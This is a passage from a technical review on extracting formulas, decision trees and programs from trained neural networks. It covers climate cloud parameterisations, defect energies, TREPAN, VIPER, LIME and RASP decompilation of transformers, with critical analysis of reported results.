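Many physical laws imply that some quantity stays constant, so researchers can also test a formula by checking whether that quantity stays constant in recordings. For the pendulum equation dv/dt = −sin z, the quantity is the energy ½v² − cos z, whose two parts change at opposite rates, −v sin z and +v sin z. A wrong force would imply a different energy, which would usually vary as a real pendulum swings.

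The check is informative only if nobody built conservation into the model. The energy-based networks of Cranmer and colleagues conserve their own energy by construction, whether or not they have learned the right energy function. The researchers also recovered the same formula for kinetic energy in every system, although the forces differed, and this result is more informative. It agrees with physics, where the formula for a body's kinetic energy doesn't depend on the forces acting on it.

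Prediction errors were a poor guide to whether energy was conserved. For springs in two dimensions, the energy-based network had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.045 for the ordinary network with the L1 penalty. For springs with friction, which lose energy, its error was only slightly higher than the ordinary network's, at 0.35 compared with 0.30. For charges in three dimensions, where energy is conserved, its error was nearly four times the ordinary network's.

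A law should also apply to problems that played no part in its discovery, as Newton's law did when Le Verrier used it to find a planet. Vafa and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with the board game Othello as well as with orbits. They trained networks to predict the next move in millions of games, and the networks almost always chose a legal one. When they trained one of the networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real board. The network had apparently retained little about the board beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

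Even so, such partial knowledge can transfer to new tasks. After training on moves, the transformer learned to tell which player had more pieces on the board with 95.6% accuracy, while an identical transformer without that training reached 75.4%. Networks that relied more on the true board tended to do better on new tasks, but the correlation ranged from about 0.5 to 0.97 depending on the task. A formula or network that does well on one new task may therefore have captured only the part of the law needed for that task. Choosing tasks that would expose the missing part requires a rival explanation to test against, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when someone can specify the candidate explanation in advance.

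## Distilled equations outside low-dimensional physics

Most of the laws discussed so far relate a few quantities that physicists had already named. A climate model, a sheet of atoms or a layer of a language model involves hundreds or thousands of numbers, far too many for a formula search, so a person or another program has to reduce them first. In most of the cases below, researchers fitted the formula to data or simulations and used a network as a guide or for comparison, so these are not strictly distillations. The clearest exceptions are the experiments on language models.

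### Cloud cover in a climate model

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, typically 50 to 100 kilometres wide, and stores the average temperature, humidity and other properties of each. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so the model needs a formula, called a parameterisation, to estimate how much of each cell is cloudy from these averages. The standard formula in the ICON climate model relies almost entirely on relative humidity.

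Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, looked for a better equation for cloud cover. They took data from a simulation with cells 2.5 kilometres wide and averaged it over 80-kilometre cells. They listed 24 candidate inputs: seven quantities such as temperature and wind speed, the first and second derivatives of each with respect to height, and three others, including the share of land.

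The researchers then ranked the candidate inputs by training a network on each one alone, keeping the one that predicted best, and repeatedly adding whichever remaining input helped most. The first five chosen were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature, and the rate at which relative humidity changes with height. The researchers gave these five to PySR and another genetic program. From about 600 formulas, they kept those that fitted well, made sense to them, and obeyed most of seven physical conditions, such as the condition that extra humidity never reduces cloud.

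They compared the results with older formulas, polynomials and networks on a Pareto front of error against the number of fitted constants. Their preferred formula has 11 constants and an R² of 0.94. A network with the same five inputs reached 0.962, and one with only four inputs also did slightly better than the formula. The formula's typical error was about 10 percentage points of cloud cover, compared with 5.5 for a network that used all 24 inputs.

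The formula adds three parts. One depends on humidity and temperature, one on the change of humidity with height, and the third is

−1 / (water/1.16 + ice/0.31 + 1.06)

with water and ice in milligrams per kilogram of air. If there is neither, this part subtracts 94 percentage points of cloud. A milligram of ice counts as much as nearly four of water, which the researchers trace to the different distributions of ice and water in the fine simulation.

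Experts could learn the most from the second part, because the other four inputs were already well-known predictors. This part adds the most cloud where humidity drops sharply with height, as it does above stratocumulus, the thin, low cloud decks that cover large areas of ocean. Coarse models have long produced too little stratocumulus, and ICON compensates by artificially raising the humidity there. But the evidence for the second part is mixed. When the researchers refitted the formula to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations, they could drop this part without any loss. They also warn that even the fine simulation distorts low clouds.

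Because the researchers could read the formula, they could correct a flaw in it. In some dry cases it predicted more cloud as humidity fell, which broke one of the physical conditions. They calculated where this began and stopped the humidity term from falling any further, which affected about 1% of the data. The 24-input network broke the same condition in very humid air, and they saw no comparably easy repair. The formula also needed less data to adapt. After refitting to one column of air at one moment in ERA5, its typical error was 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for the best networks, though the networks were more accurate than the formula once they had more data.

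A formula that fits stored data may still fail inside a climate model, where its errors change the simulated weather it is applied to next. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model*, therefore ran the cloud cover formula in the climate model ICON. The simulated radiation was unrealistic until they retuned 24 of the model's parameters. Over a 20-year simulation, the error in cloud cover was then 15% lower globally and 76% lower over the Southern Ocean than with the old formula, which they had also retuned. Over Canada and Greenland, where ICON already had too much cloud, the new version had even more. The improvements were greatest over oceans with low cloud, which gives some support to the part of the formula that was not needed for ERA5.

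### Ocean eddies

Ocean models have a similar problem with eddies, which are often too small for the grid but affect the large currents. Grundner and colleagues credit Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton with the first automated discovery of an equation for a climate application, in 2020. Zanna and Bolton used a relevance vector machine, which, like SINDy, selects a few terms from a hand-written library. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) describes how Zanna and Bolton compared their equation with a network trained on the same data and with a formula theorists derived by hand.

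The choice of library matters here because a more expressive library also makes the regression more complex and computationally demanding, according to *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023). *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) reports that a later equation for a simplified ocean matched deep networks on data like the training data and generalised better. However, the equation depends on high-order derivatives of the flow, which Grundner and colleagues doubt that a climate model could always compute.

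It is less clear that such equations tell experts anything new, because theorists can derive some of them on paper. Suppose u and v vary smoothly within a cell of width Δ. The average of their product then differs from the product of their averages by approximately

(Δ²/12) · (du/dx) · (dv/dx)

This difference is the effect of the unresolved motion, and the formula is the first term of a Taylor series. *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data* (2023) reports that a standard search on simulated turbulence kept returning formulas of this known type. Their predictions had correlations above 0.95 with the true values, but simulations that used them became unstable. *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure* (2025) obtained a stable formula by also scoring candidates on how energy moves between large and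 small scales. That formula also follows from the Taylor series if one keeps more terms. The researchers mainly learned that fitting the average effect of the eddies was the wrong target.

### Epidemics and genes

An epidemic in a thousand cities has at least a thousand variables. Researchers usually reduce them by assuming that every city follows the same rule:

dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · G(xᵢ, xⱼ)

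Here xᵢ is the infected share of city i, and Aᵢⱼ measures the travel from city j to city i. F has one variable and G has two, however many cities there are. In a simple epidemic, F is −r·xᵢ, which represents recovery, and G is b·(1 − xᵢ)·xⱼ, which represents infection of healthy people. In gene regulation, xᵢ is the activity of gene i, and G is often a curve that levels off as xⱼ grows. The assumption is almost the same as the one built into the graph networks that recovered forces.

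In *Discovering network dynamics with neural symbolic regression*, Zihan Yu, Jingtao Ding and Yong Li (2025) used a reduction of this kind, with pretrained networks to guide the search. They recovered the equations of ten test systems. On real data about gene regulation and microbial communities, their formulas more than halved the prediction errors of existing models. The reduction requires a map of the connections between the cities or genes, and it would give misleading results if they followed different rules from one another.

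### Materials

Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin (2025), in *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials*, studied sheets a few atoms thick in which some atoms are missing or replaced. One simulated sheet of molybdenum disulphide has 192 atoms and therefore 576 coordinates. The researchers ignored all the intact atoms and assumed that the energy is a sum over pairs of defects, each depending only on the distance between the two. That left one variable per formula. For a missing molybdenum atom and a missing sulphur atom at distance x, they found

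energy per defect = 4.895 + (0.88·cos(8 − 2x) − 1) · x² · e⁻ˣ

They compared their formulas with graph networks on the same material. The errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt:

| Model | Up to 3 defects | 4 to 25 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, all atoms | 58 | 136 |
| Graph network, defects only | 4 | 23 |
| Formulas | 4 | 50 |

Leaving out the intact atoms improved the network far more than switching from formulas to a network did. The formulas were less accurate for sheets crowded with defects, where groups of three or more influence one another.

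Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin point out that the fading wave in their formula resembles known quantum effects, and suggest it may be a physical hypothesis. The resemblance is weak evidence, because they supplied the search with cosines and exponentials and required sensible behaviour at large distances. They acknowledge that the formulas aren't unique and reflect the user's intuition and experience. Each new material or pair of defect types also needs its own formula.

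When experts can't name the right variables, researchers can try training a network to find them. Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, set out to predict the energy stored in a stretched sheet from a 784-pixel image. The sheets were simulated, each with a stiff region in the shape of a handwritten digit and a soft background.

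| Variables in the formula | R² on new images |
|---|---|
| Individual pixels | 0.434 |
| Four, from a network trained to reconstruct the image | 0.107 |
| Four, from a network trained to predict the energy | 0.958 |
| Two, from a network trained together with the formula | 0.944 |

The second row shows that variables can describe an image well and still be useless for a particular question. The last row is the method that Jacobson and colleagues propose, and its formula is short:

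energy = 1.213·z₁² + 2.274·z₁z₂ + 11.363·z₂ + 158.08

But z₂ alone has a correlation of 0.969 with the energy, so it accounts for about 94% of the variation. The network that computes z₂ from the pixels has therefore nearly predicted the energy already, and nobody has written that network as a formula. Jacobson and colleagues can show which pixels raise or lower z₂, but only one image at a time.

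They had more success with a real material, 784 thin films of platinum and gold. A network reduced each film's X-ray pattern to two variables, from which a nine-term formula predicted hardness with an R² of 0.73 on new films. The best single traditional measurement from the patterns reached about 0.5. As one of the variables rises, the peaks in the pattern broaden, which indicates smaller crystals. Metallurgists already knew that smaller crystals make metals harder. The peaks also shift in a way that indicates compression, and the crystals' preferred orientation changes. The researchers offer the links between hardness and these last two changes as hypotheses for experiments. Since all three changes accompany the same variable, the formula can't separate their effects.

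### Human choice

Studies of human choice usually have few inputs, because the researchers write the questions, but the data are noisy. If ten people answer a question on which opinion is evenly split, the share choosing one option typically differs from the true share by about 16 percentage points. A theorist who examines a model's largest errors may therefore be looking at sampling noise.

Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths (2020) proposed a remedy in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. They trained a network on so many answers that much of the noise averaged out, then compared a short model with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers. Large gaps suggest that the short model is missing a predictable pattern. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. They used the gaps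 to add principles about the groups at risk, such as differences in age, and to identify new effects, which they tested separately. People wrote every term of the resulting model, so psychologists could read it.

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson et al., 2021) applied neural networks to about ten thousand choices between gambles. Classical theories value a gamble by adding up its possible payoffs, each adjusted by one curve and weighted by its probability, which is adjusted by another. The researchers let networks learn these curves, then relaxed the theories' assumptions step by step. Predictions improved greatly once the value of one gamble could depend on the other. Their shorter final model switches between two payoff curves and two probability curves and predicts almost as well as the most flexible network. A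 network still controls the switching, so that part of the theory remains opaque.

### A language model's arithmetic

Besides multiplication, Tan and colleagues extracted formulas for three other tasks performed by the same small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It added three-digit numbers, converted Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counted the ones in a string of six binary digits. The search used one to six inputs, which were as simple as possible. As with multiplication, the candidates for addition and temperature conversion included the right formulas, but the selection rule did not choose them. For counting, the right formula was not among the candidates. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model is mostly right, with systematic errors.

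The published formulas for temperature and counting don't support that conclusion well. For temperature the selected formula is

1/((x − 168.86)(x − 129.65)) + x/(x − 51.87) + 33.79

The temperature formula gives about 32 °F for 30 °C, but the right answer is 86 °F. Either the formula contains a misprint or the search was fitting values far from the correct conversion, for example because the wrong number was taken from the model's written answer. The counting formula ignores the last two digits and gives about −2.5 for 000101. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to proofs that transformers of limited precision can't count exactly in inputs of arbitrary length, but those proofs have little bearing on six-digit inputs, which allow only 64 different strings. Although these tasks have few variables, the search didn't produce formulas that explain the model's answers.

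### Formulas in place of a language model's layers

Tan and colleagues replaced parts of a working language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with formulas. Each of the model's 28 layers contains an MLP, a small network that takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. The researchers reduced the inputs and outputs using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums that vary most in the data. They kept 32 sums for the input and eight for the output. PySR then fitted eight formulas, one for each output sum.

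They measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words between which the model is undecided. The original model scored 10.79. The table gives the increase under three treatments, starting with the layers that matter least:

| MLPs treated | Replaced by formulas | Kept, but with PCA compression | Removed | Speed gain with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
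| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 12.6% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |

For up to three layers, the formulas hurt performance almost exactly as much as compression alone. Tan and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is the dimension reduction, not the formulas. With more layers, the formulas did better than the original MLPs, perhaps because those MLPs had not been trained on compressed inputs, while PySR had fitted the formulas to such inputs.

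Deleting one MLP raises perplexity by 0.57 (see the column for removed MLPs), and replacing it with formulas raises it by 0.44, so the formulas restore only about a fifth of what the MLP contributed. For two to seven layers, they restore between a quarter and a third. Most of an MLP's contribution therefore lies outside the 32 inputs and eight outputs that PCA kept. The experiment can't show whether short formulas exist for the rest, because the search covered only what PCA kept. The formulas can also do harm. In the model's second layer, they raised perplexity by 1,982, while compression alone raised it by 4.8.

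The gain in speed is also less useful than it sounds. In Tan and colleagues' own figures, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity as the version with five replaced layers, 14.21, and runs 14% faster. It is both faster and lower in perplexity than the versions with six and seven replaced layers. Tan and colleagues nevertheless place all the versions with one to seven replaced layers on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size.

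These formulas explain very little. Each of their 32 variables is a weighted sum of 1,536 internal numbers, chosen because it varies a lot rather than for its meaning. Tan and colleagues report only the formulas' effects on speed, memory and perplexity, not the formulas themselves. A reader who had all eight formulas for one layer would still need to work out what the variables stand for, which is most of the original problem.

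### Who chose the variables

The formulas that experts could use were written in variables people had named before the search began, such as humidity, the distance between two defects or the payoff of a gamble. Networks helped by ranking those variables or by showing what a short model had missed. When a program built its own variables and trained them for the prediction, the formulas were short and accurate, but the complexity moved into the network that computes the variables. Variables chosen only to summarise the inputs, as in the image reconstruction and the language model, lost much of the information needed for the prediction.

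Symbolic regression can return different formulas from run to run even when the input variable is well understood. Jacobson and colleagues also looked for the energy of the boundary between two copper crystals as a function of only the angle between the crystals. Repeated PySR runs on the same 96 simulated boundaries returned formulas with different mixtures of square roots, logarithms and cosines, and their R² on new data ranged from 0.60 to 0.93.

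## Extracting rules and decision trees from networks

Symbolic regression suits networks that output a quantity. Many networks instead output a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease or which way to move a paddle, and a decision tree or a list of rules often describes these networks better. Researchers have extracted rules from networks since the late 1980s. Some methods analyze the network's weights, and others only feed it inputs and record its outputs.

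A unit's weights can be turned into rules. Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs (a, b and c), each with a weight of 2, and a constant of −3. The total is positive only if at least two inputs are on, so the unit is active when "at least two of a, b and c" holds. Several early methods treated every hidden unit as a switch like this, although real units also take values in between. These methods could only produce rules in which every condition must hold, so this unit needed three rules (a and b, a and c, b and c). A unit that is active when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on would need 184,756 rules. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, report that such methods typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

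Some newer methods still use the network's internal activations. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that records which neurons are active when an image contains a certain feature, fits a tree to those activations, and turns each path through the tree into a rule. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that uses internal activations to extract a tree faster than the best known methods that use only data or queries. It assumes that the activations encode the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear form, which may not be true of a given network.

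### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's method, TREPAN, only queries the network, so it also works on other black-box models. They call the network an oracle because it can label any example, real or artificial.

TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers. The tree starts as a single leaf and grows by one question at a time. The next leaf to expand is the one with the highest value of

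reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is how often the leaf's answer matches the network's. A leaf that 40% of cases reach, with a fidelity of 0.9, scores 0.04. One that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, scores 0.05 and therefore comes first.

Choosing a good question takes many examples, and ordinary tree-building programs run short of them. With 300 patients, four even splits leave about 19 at each leaf. TREPAN generates artificial patients who fit the answers on the path to a leaf, and labels them with the network, until it has at least 1,000 examples there. It draws each feature separately from the values in the training data, so some artificial patients have combinations of features that no real patient has. Some of the tree's questions may therefore copy the network's behaviour in cases that never arise.

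The questions have the form "at least m of these n conditions". TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the network's yes answers from its no answers, then tries adding others. Each time it adds one, it either leaves m unchanged or raises it by one. The result might be "at least two of over 60, chest pain during exercise, and high cholesterol". A tree that tested one condition at a time would need five questions to express this.

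TREPAN stops splitting a leaf when it can establish with 95% confidence that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the cases that reach that leaf. In the experiments, the tree could have at most 15 questions. The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that builds trees directly from the correct answers.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN questions | C4.5 accuracy | C4.5 questions |
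|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 71.0% | 17.5 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 84.4% | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 90.3% | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 89.2% | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene) was not statistically significant. The trees are less compact than they look, because one question can contain several conditions. If each condition is counted separately, TREPAN's promoter trees were twice the size of C4.5's, and only its protein-coding trees were clearly smaller. The networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units.

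### What a fidelity score leaves open

On promoters, the trees matched the correct answers more often than they matched the network. This can happen because a tree's fidelity to the network only partly determines its accuracy.

Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a tree agrees with it on 950. In each of the other 50 cases the tree gives the opposite answer, so exactly one of the two is right. If the network is wrong in d of those 50 cases, the tree's number of correct answers is

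900 − (50 − d) + d = 850 + 2d

The tree is right on 850 cases if d = 0 and on 950 if d = 50, so its accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Finding the exact figure requires comparing the tree's answers with the correct ones. By the same arithmetic, the trees corrected the network on about 5.7% of cases on the promoters and made new mistakes on about 8.7%.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes a successor to TREPAN with a probabilistic limit on how often the tree disagrees with the classifier, but not on how often either is wrong. The paper uses the method to study gender bias in language models.

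High fidelity doesn't show that the tree and the network share reasons either. If a network answers no in 95% of cases, a tree with one leaf that always answers no has 95% fidelity. A tree might also use a patient's age where the network uses blood pressure, and the two would agree for as long as age and blood pressure rose together. (Cynthia Rudin has argued that for high-stakes decisions people should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes.)

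*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets stricter conditions for a surrogate. The surrogate's average accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's, and it must still match the model after researchers disable every component except those the surrogate names. For example, if a rule attributes the decisions to one layer's attention, the researchers make the attention in all other layers uniform and check the match again. This directly tests whether the surrogate describes how the model reaches its decisions, but it requires access to the model's internals.

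### Soft decision trees

A question about one pixel reveals little about an image. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, therefore used trees in which each question involves the whole image. A node multiplies every pixel by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

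p = σ(β(x·w + b))

Here x is the image, w the list of weights (the filter) and b the constant. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. Because all these quantities vary smoothly, all parts of the tree can learn together, as in a network. The tree learns from a mixture of the correct labels and the network's probabilities, which add information the labels lack, such as that a particular 3 looks a little like an 8.

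| Data | Tree trained on labels only | Tree trained with the network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Capital letters, described by measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Training the tree on the network's predictions closed about half of the accuracy gap on digits but only a sixth on letters. Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the accuracies limit what it can be. On digits, the tree and the network are both right at least 96.0% of the time, so they agree at least that often. They disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ, so fidelity is at most 97.6%. On letters, fidelity is between 77% and 85%.

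The digit tree has a depth of 8, so it has 255 questions, each with its own filter of 784 pixel weights. A reader can follow one decision by looking at eight filters displayed as pictures. In a smaller tree, one filter responds to the two strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8. The filters for the letter measurements are harder to interpret because they are just lists of numbers.

### VIPER

A network that plays a game or controls a machine computes a policy, a rule for selecting an action in each situation. A policy is harder to copy than a classifier because one wrong move by the copy can lead to a situation that the network would never have reached, where the copy has no examples to learn from. A method called DAGGER addresses this by letting the copy play and labeling every situation it reaches with the action the network would select. It then adds these examples to the training data,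 retrains the copy and repeats the process.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on this with VIPER, which concentrates on the decisions that matter most. It uses an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the player takes action a in situation s and then acts as the network would. Each situation gets the weight

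V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected reward if the network chooses the action, and the minimum is over all actions. In Pong the weight is small while the ball is far away, because the player can still correct any move, and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to these weights, fits an ordinary decision tree, repeats the process and keeps the best tree.

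Bastani and colleagues also prove that a more faithful copy can be a worse player. In their example a player moves along a corridor. The network's policy is to go left until it reaches a certain square, then step down to a large prize. A policy of always going left differs from it on just one square, but misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy of always going right differs almost everywhere, but ends at a prize nearly as large. For their experiments they report rewards and not fidelity:

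| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes, including leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The Atari tree takes seven numbers as input, such as the position and speed of the ball, which another program has to extract from the screen.

The main purpose of these trees was to make formal proofs possible. In toy Pong, the player keeps a ball from hitting the floor, and both the tree's decisions and the ball's motion are piecewise linear. Bastani and colleagues could therefore write "the ball starts in the upper half and does not come back up within 40 steps" as a set of linear inequalities. Any solution is a starting position from which the tree loses, and they used a solver to search for one. The tree had played perfectly in test games,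 but the solver found a losing position near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. After the researchers added one question to the tree, the solver proved that it never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

The original network did not make this mistake, though it may make others that nobody has found. The proof covers only the tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree instead of the network.

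In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) examined whether such results also hold for the networks. They extracted trees from networks that steer groups of five to seven simulated drones, and checked the trees for 18 properties. The trees satisfied 16, including a limit of 1% on the probability of a collision. Fidelity was 97.9%, so a tree and its network would choose different actions about four times per drone in a flight of 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also simulated the networks, and the results differed from those for the trees by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the results hold for the networks in flights like the simulated ones, but it does not prove that they do.

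### Tree size as the price of fidelity

Ordinary trees grow large partly because each question concerns only one variable. For example, a network might take two variables between 0 and 1 and output yes when the first is larger. Its boundary is a diagonal line, which the tree has to approximate with a staircase. A regular staircase with k steps takes 2k − 1 questions and disagrees with the network on 1/(4k) of the unit square, so 95% fidelity takes 9 questions, 99% takes 49 and 99.9% takes 499. A soft tree needs only one question, because its filter can subtract one variable from the other. Some functions require far larger ordinary trees. A tree needs over a million leaves to determine whether a string of 20 bits has an odd number of ones, while a program with a loop needs a few lines.

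The published trees can also become large. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed 127 nodes for a reward of 20 and 769 for the maximum of 21, while DAGGER needed 3,459 and 7,967 for the same rewards. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had about 1,800 questions at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. Well-chosen variables can make a tree much more faithful. Trees that used the drones' raw observations reached a fidelity of only 78.2%, and hand-made features such as the distance to the nearest target raised it to 97.9%.

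A computer can check a tree with thousands of questions, but such a tree is much less useful to people. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible tradeoff between size and performance, so some of their size is avoidable. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shortens extracted trees step by step, so readers can see how a large tree becomes a small one. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, extract simpler policies, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, from previously collected experience.

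Some black-box models can be distilled with perfect fidelity. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a program can convert a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, into the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer. But even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard.

### Explaining one decision at a time

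If no small tree matches a network everywhere, a simple model may still match it near one input. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a linear model there. To explain the classification of a document, it deletes words at random, records the black box's output for each altered version, and gives each word a weight so as to minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

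Here f is the black box, g is the linear model, and π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original. Only a few words are allowed nonzero weights, which keeps the explanation short.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. The classifier was therefore usually right for reasons that wouldn't hold for other texts.

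In 2025, Kei Sen Fong and Mehul Motani introduced SLIME, which fits a formula instead and uses real data points near the input as well as artificial ones. Tan and colleagues tested both methods on five inputs from each of their eight datasets, six for classification and two for regression.

The detailed results mostly support their claim that SLIME is consistently more faithful. For classification, SLIME's probabilities at the chosen input were closer to the network's in 27 of 30 cases, equally close in two and further away in one. Over the surrounding neighbourhood it had the higher cross-entropy, a measure of error in probabilities, in four cases, once by 15.9 to 1.2. SLIME won all ten regression cases, but in four of them its R² was negative, which means that a constant would have predicted better. One of these four formulas, for house prices in California, was

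−0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅

where x₀ is income, x₂ is rooms per household and x₅ is people per household. It is easy to read, but a reader who trusted it would be misled.

LIME's scores in the regression cases are suspiciously bad, with an R² as low as −74. A constant is a special case of a linear model, so a linear model should rarely do much worse than a constant when it is tested in the neighbourhood it was fitted to. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which probably fitted its linear model to a different neighbourhood from the one used for testing. The comparison therefore can't show how much of SLIME's advantage comes from using formulas.

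Even a good local explanation reveals little about the rest of the model. For a pendulum on Earth, a line fitted near a length of one metre shows the period rising by about one second per metre, while a line fitted near a quarter of a metre shows it rising by about two. Both slopes are correct, but neither reveals that the period is proportional to the square root of the length, or how far from the chosen length the line stays accurate. LIME's explanations can also change from run to run because it samples at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that linear models became much less faithful as the networks gained layers, even close to a single input.

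The choice of what to vary also limits what an explanation can reveal. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as retro. Hiding patches can't explain that decision, because the sepia tone belongs to the whole picture.

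## Recovering programs from transformers

A short program can completely describe tasks such as copying a list or counting characters, where the same few steps work for an input of any length, whereas a decision tree describes them poorly because it divides inputs into cases. Decompilation means recovering such a program from the weights of a trained network. Most of the research concerns transformers and builds on a programming language whose operations mirror theirs.

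### A language shaped like a transformer

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, such as words, characters or numbers, and stores a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the network uses the stored lists to compute weights for the other positions, then adds the weighted average of their contents to the position's own list. Each layer has one or more attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. An MLP then processes each position separately.

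Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, reduced these steps to a small language called RASP. It has three main kinds of operation:

- *select* compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition
- *aggregate* averages, for each position, the values at the positions selected for it
- *elementwise* operations calculate something at each position from the values already there

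Select and aggregate together correspond to attention, and elementwise operations correspond to the MLP. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) gives two lines of RASP that reverse a string:

flip = select(indices, opp_index, EQ)

reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)

Here "indices" numbers the positions from 0, and "opp_index" is the length minus 1 minus the index. In "cat", position 0 has an "opp_index" of 2, so it selects position 2 and fetches the t. Position 1 fetches the a and position 2 fetches the c, which gives "tac".

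A program like this also predicts what size of transformer the task needs. Finding the length takes one round of attention and fetching the letters takes another, so reversal needs at least two layers. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks and found that RASP helped predict how many layers and heads they needed. But the attention in the network they trained to reverse strings only partly matched the program. So even when a RASP program exists for a task, a trained network may not use it.

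### Easier routes to a readable program

Going from a program to a network is much easier. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. Researchers know exactly which algorithm such a transformer runs, so they can check whether an interpretability tool finds it. Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone to compile a full language model this way.

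The compiler can also produce training data for a decompiler. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes generating random RASP programs and compiling each one, which gives pairs of programs and weights. Several groups have recovered programs from compiled transformers. Their results are only weak evidence that programs can be recovered from ordinary trained networks, because a compiler arranges the weights to follow a program and training is not designed to do this.

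Another approach is to constrain the training. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a modified transformer that learns from examples in the usual way and then converts automatically into a discrete, readable program. The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues (2026) uses a similar method, and other researchers force most of a transformer's weights to be zero. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) reports that Friedman and colleagues' design has difficulty with long inputs and with finding short programs. Constrained training also cannot recover a program from a network that has already been trained normally.

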